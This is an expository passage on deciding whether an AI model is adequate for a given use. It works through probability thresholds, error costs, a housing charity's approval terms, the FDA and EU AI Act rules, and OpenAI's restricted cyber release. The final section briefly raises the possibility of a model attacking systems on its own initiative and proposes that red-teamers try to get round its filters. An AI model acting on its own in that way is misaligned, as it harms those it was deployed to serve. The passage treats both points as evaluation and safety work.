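*p* is the probability that the model meets the required standard, which is easy to confuse with its success rate. The charity wants tenants to take the right step in 99 of 100 cases. If a large test makes it nearly certain that the true rate is about 97 in 100, *p* is close to zero.

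The consequences of a mistake therefore affect the decision twice. They help set the required success rate, which Parker says can vary with the importance of the purpose, and they determine how high *p* must be. Lusk and Elliott suggest that if the required rate already reflects these consequences, scientists might be able to assess the resulting hypothesis on its truth alone. That would partly reconcile people who want to keep social values out of scientific assessment with those who think this is impossible. Lusk and Elliott expect critics to reply that inductive risk will come back, and the rule suggests the critics are right, because after the charity has settled on 99, it still has to decide how sure it must be that the model reaches 99.

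The probability also usually differs between uses. After a trial on 200 sets of drafts, the charity might put *p* at 0.95 for ranking drafts for its lawyers. It might put *p* at 0.4 for advising tenants, where it has only a benchmark score. The bar is also higher for advising tenants, because bad advice can lead to a tenant losing her home, while a bad ranking wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time. If the charity raised the bar for tenants but kept *p* at 0.95, it would still be too lenient.

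The rule's obvious weakness is that its inputs may be guesses. Jeffrey reports that the leading school of statisticians in his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning probabilities to hypotheses, and he thought numbers for losses were even harder to justify. But a rough range is often enough. If *p* is between 0.7 and 0.95, the rule permits the use when *C* and *M* are equal and forbids it when *C* is 50 times *M*, so a more exact value of *p* wouldn't change the decision in either case.

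When evaluators cannot estimate even a range, they sometimes use the minimax criterion, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it for deciding how to respond to test results. An evaluator who applied it directly to the table above would reject every model for which *C* is greater than *M*, however good the evidence. Jeffrey considers it extremely pessimistic. It is more attractive when a single failure would be catastrophic, though even then it leaves out anything the evaluator does know about *p*.

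The rule also doesn't account for who is harmed by a wrong decision. Tenants suffer most if the charity relies on a bad model, and some also lose out if it rejects a good one and nobody answers them at midnight. Because the charity's managers don't risk losing their own homes, they could easily set *C* too low without meaning to.

### Choices between yes and no

An approver can usually pay for more testing before she accepts or rejects a model. With *p* at 0.9, *C* at 50 and *M* at 1, her best choice without more evidence is to reject the model, with an expected loss of 0.9. A test that settled the question for certain would remove that loss, so it would be worth up to 0.9 on the same scale, and a less reliable test would be worth less.

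She can also approve a restricted use. Suppose that having a lawyer check each answer reduces the cost of relying on an inadequate model from 50 to 5, and that the checking itself costs 0.3. The expected cost of the restricted use is

0.1 × 5 + 0.3 = 0.8,

which is slightly better than rejecting the model. If checking cost more than 0.4, rejection would be better. The checked use also needs its own evidence, since the charity has to show that lawyers really do catch most of the bad answers.

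### Practical goals and wishful thinking

Elliott and McKaughan (2014) go further than Rudner in *Nonepistemic Values and the Multiple Goals of Science*. They argue that people can legitimately judge a scientific representation by how well it fits both the world and its users' needs, and that practical values can sometimes override accuracy.

One of their cases, which Lusk and Elliott retell, is a method that the state of California tried for assessing toxic chemicals. It produced slightly more false positives and false negatives than the standard method, but it was vastly faster. The standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while awaiting assessment.

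The less accurate method can protect people better if it is much faster. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 untested chemicals, 100 are harmful. The standard method assesses 50 a year and is right 95 per cent of the time, while the fast one assesses 500 a year and is right 90 per cent of the time. After two years, the standard method has caught nine or ten harmful chemicals and the fast method has caught about 90. The fast method has also wrongly labelled about 90 harmless chemicals as harmful, against four or five for the standard method. Whether the fast method is better depends on how one weighs those false alarms against the harm it prevents.

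Letting practical goals outweigh accuracy could invite wishful thinking. For example, a company might conclude that its product is safe because that would be convenient. The philosopher Daniel Steel criticised Elliott and McKaughan's view, and Lusk and Elliott think he had in mind cases where scientists fudge data or rig experiments for practical reasons.

Lusk and Elliott reply that the term "overriding" conflates different cases. In their framework, people use practical values to help choose the purpose and set its requirements, including a minimum standard of accuracy. A method has to meet all of the requirements, so speed can't compensate for accuracy below the minimum. Above the minimum, people can rank methods by their combinations of speed and accuracy. A very accurate method that treated every chemical as a special case could still fail, because it would be slow and manufacturers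 couldn't predict its results. Whether a method meets the requirements is a question of fact. Douglas's similar safeguard is that values must not serve as evidence or override it.

The threshold rule makes the same distinction easy to apply. A practical consideration may affect *C* or *M*, but it may change *p* only if it affects whether the model will do the job. For instance, the charity's model answers within seconds, which is a reason to think it adequate for a tenant with a deadline in the morning. If the charity has promised its funders a spring launch, breaking that promise could count as a drawback of rejecting the model, but the promise doesn't make the answers more likely to be right.

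This leaves room for abuse, since a charity that wants to launch can give *M* a large value. It helps to write down the purpose, the minimum standards and the ratio of costs before anyone sees the results. Rudner thought scientists become more objective partly by being precise about their value judgements, and an outsider can at least challenge a written ratio.

### Writing the approval

An approval can include the restrictions that made the use acceptable. The housing charity might write:

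> Until 31 March 2027, the model may draft replies to tenants in England about deposits and repairs. A housing lawyer must read each reply in full before the charity sends it. Questions about eviction go straight to a lawyer. Each month, a second lawyer will check 60 replies chosen at random from those sent. The charity will suspend the model if three or more are seriously wrong. It will test the model again before further use if the provider changes the model, if the law on deposits or repairs changes, or if any lawyer has to read more than 40 replies a day.

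The limit of 40 replies a day protects the human review. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes as output grew. An approval that depends on review has to leave reviewers enough time to do it.

The monitoring rule also involves inductive risk. Suppose the charity can accept one seriously wrong reply in 100. If that is still the true rate, a random sample of 60 will contain three or more such replies in about 2 per cent of months, and the charity will suspend the model needlessly. If the rate has risen to five in 100, the rule has a 58 per cent chance of triggering a suspension in a given month and an 83 per cent chance of doing so within two months. Suspending the model at two bad replies instead of three would raise the monthly chance to 81 per cent at the higher rate, but would also raise the monthly chance of a needless suspension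 to 12 per cent. The charity has to choose between those limits by comparing the harm from bad replies with the harm from stopping the service.

The expiry date guards against changes that nobody notices. Tenants may start asking about new kinds of contract, or lawyers may become so used to good drafts that they read them less carefully. Neither change would set off any of the listed triggers, and a sample of 60 could easily miss a small decline. When the date arrives, the charity has to find current evidence or stop using the model.

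### Rules that tie approval to a stated use

In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes a seven-step procedure of this kind for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The company states the question the model will help answer, defines the model's context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model's output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context. The key ideas in the early steps come from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, so a regulator has already applied a method for scientific models to AI models.

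The FDA defines the context of use as the model's specific role and scope in answering the question. A company must state in its description whether other evidence will also be used. Parker's definition covers the users, their method and the circumstances, so the company would have to write a fuller description to meet it.

Risk in this framework depends on the model's influence, meaning how much its output counts relative to other evidence, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two invented examples:

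| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Predicts which trial participants are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after a dose | Checks images of vials for the wrong fill volume |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

For a high-risk model, the FDA recommends stricter performance criteria and may ask for more information. If Drug B's manufacturer stopped measuring samples, the same model would have more influence and therefore a higher risk.

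This works in the same direction as the threshold rule. Serious consequences raise *C*, and independent checks reduce the harm that an inadequate model can do. But neither of the two risk factors includes *M*. If the company rejects a good model for Drug A, low-risk participants spend 24 hours under observation for no medical benefit. That burden is small compared with a death, but in other cases rejecting a good model could do great harm. The framework also sets no minimum for the probability that a model is adequate.

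The FDA's recommendations don't cover drug discovery, and they would not be binding even in final form. They do not seem to be final yet, since the trade press still called them a draft in February 2026 (Davies, 2026, *The FDA*) and in September (Vaibhavi M., 2026, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI Model Credibility*).

The European Union's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use, including the conditions of use, that the provider (the organisation that supplies it) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Many of the Act's strictest duties depend on this purpose, because a system counts as high-risk if its purpose falls into certain categories, such as screening job applicants. Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

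A deployer that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties. Suppose a company buys a general writing assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants. If this makes the system high-risk, the law treats the company as its provider, who must meet the requirements for testing, documentation and risk management. This puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new use, much as Parker's view does. However, moving a system from one low-risk purpose to another doesn't trigger these duties, although the old evidence may be just as irrelevant to the new purpose.

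An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. For now, a company that ranks applicants this way has to decide largely for itself what evidence the new use needs.

### Releasing a model for some uses only

Developers also approve models for some uses while restricting others. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its own safety framework. When it released the model for public use in September 2026, it limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group.

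Evidence that Astra is very good at cyberattacks is a sound reason for the restriction, because the possible damage is so large that even a modest chance of misuse could justify withholding the functions. But people who defend networks could also use them to find weaknesses before criminals do. Giving access to a small group preserves some of that benefit, provided OpenAI has good evidence about who the group's members are and how well they protect their access.

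The public release needs different evidence. High cyber scores can't show that the restrictions will hold when determined users try to get round them, or that the model won't attack something on its own initiative while doing an ordinary job. The most direct test of the restrictions would be to give skilled attackers the public version, with its filters on, and see how much of the withheld ability they can recover. Their failure would be more reassuring if they had plenty of time and skill. The result would also apply only to the combination of model and filters they tested, so OpenAI would need to repeat the test after changing either.
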